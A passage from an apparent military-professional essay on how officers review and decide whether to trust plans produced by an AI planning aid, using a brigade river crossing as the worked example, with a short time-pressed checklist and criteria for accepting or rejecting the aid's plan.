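The signs that would reopen the decision resemble the "condition checks" that Leuthold describes from a river-crossing exercise by the 1st Cavalry Division. Commanders there moved to the next phase once certain conditions were met, such as the enemy no longer being able to fire directly on the crossing site, and used the clock only as a guide. Good news can also reopen the decision. If 80 vehicles have crossed after two hours, the aid's rate was right after all, and the brigade can call the supply vehicles forward early.

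Some signs will be harder to interpret. Suppose the enemy blows up a bridge on the road its reserve is expected to take. Cohen and colleagues advise officers to explain the surprise without giving up their assessment, and then to ask whether they believe the explanation. The enemy may have destroyed the bridge by mistake or as a deception, or the reserve may have its own bridging equipment. The eight-hour estimate is now no more reliable than the best of these explanations. If the officer also has to explain away the next two reports, he or she should drop the estimate and look for one that explains all three.

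### When two minutes remain

Now suppose the reserve is already moving and the commander wants an answer in two minutes. Each hour of delay raises the break-even rate, from 30 vehicles an hour with eight hours left to about 34 with seven. The officer has time for four things:

1. Before reading the aid's reasons, say what you would do.
2. Find the number that the plan depends on, and the value at which it fails.
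3. Ask where that number came from, and call the one person who can confirm it.
4. If nobody can, choose the version that is easiest to stop or reverse.

At the river, this means dividing 240 by the hours left, calling the bridge company, and sending the fighting vehicles first if nobody answers. The short version leaves out the premortem, the alternative and the reruns, so it would probably have missed the mud. The short version rests mostly on reasoning. Officers will do it badly if they first try it under fire. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) proposes planning exercises with compulsory pauses for reflection, which would be a good place to practise.

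### When to skip the review, and when to leave the plan alone

Cohen and colleagues suggest a "quick test", under which an officer should keep questioning an assessment only if there is time, a mistake would be serious, and the situation is unfamiliar or doubtful. Otherwise, the officer should act. Their experiment didn't test this rule, and it needs to be stricter for a machine's plan, because a situation that is familiar to the officer can still be new to the machine.

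An operator can reasonably use an aid's plan without full review when the situation is within the range of conditions tested, the aid has a good measured record in those conditions, and a mistake would be easy to correct. A timetable for fuel trucks on the brigade's own roads may qualify. The unit should still review perhaps one such plan in twenty, chosen at random. Some attacks, such as an incoming missile, leave no time for review. For these, the commander has to use the test results to decide beforehand when crews may act on the system's recommendation.

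An operator shouldn't use the plan if it is unlawful, or if there is reason to think that an enemy has tampered with the aid or its data. The same applies if a mistake would be irreversible and nobody can trace the deciding number to its source, provided that the staff has a workable plan of its own. But rejecting the aid's plan gains the brigade nothing if the staff's plan uses the same bridge and a crossing rate copied from the same summer exercise.
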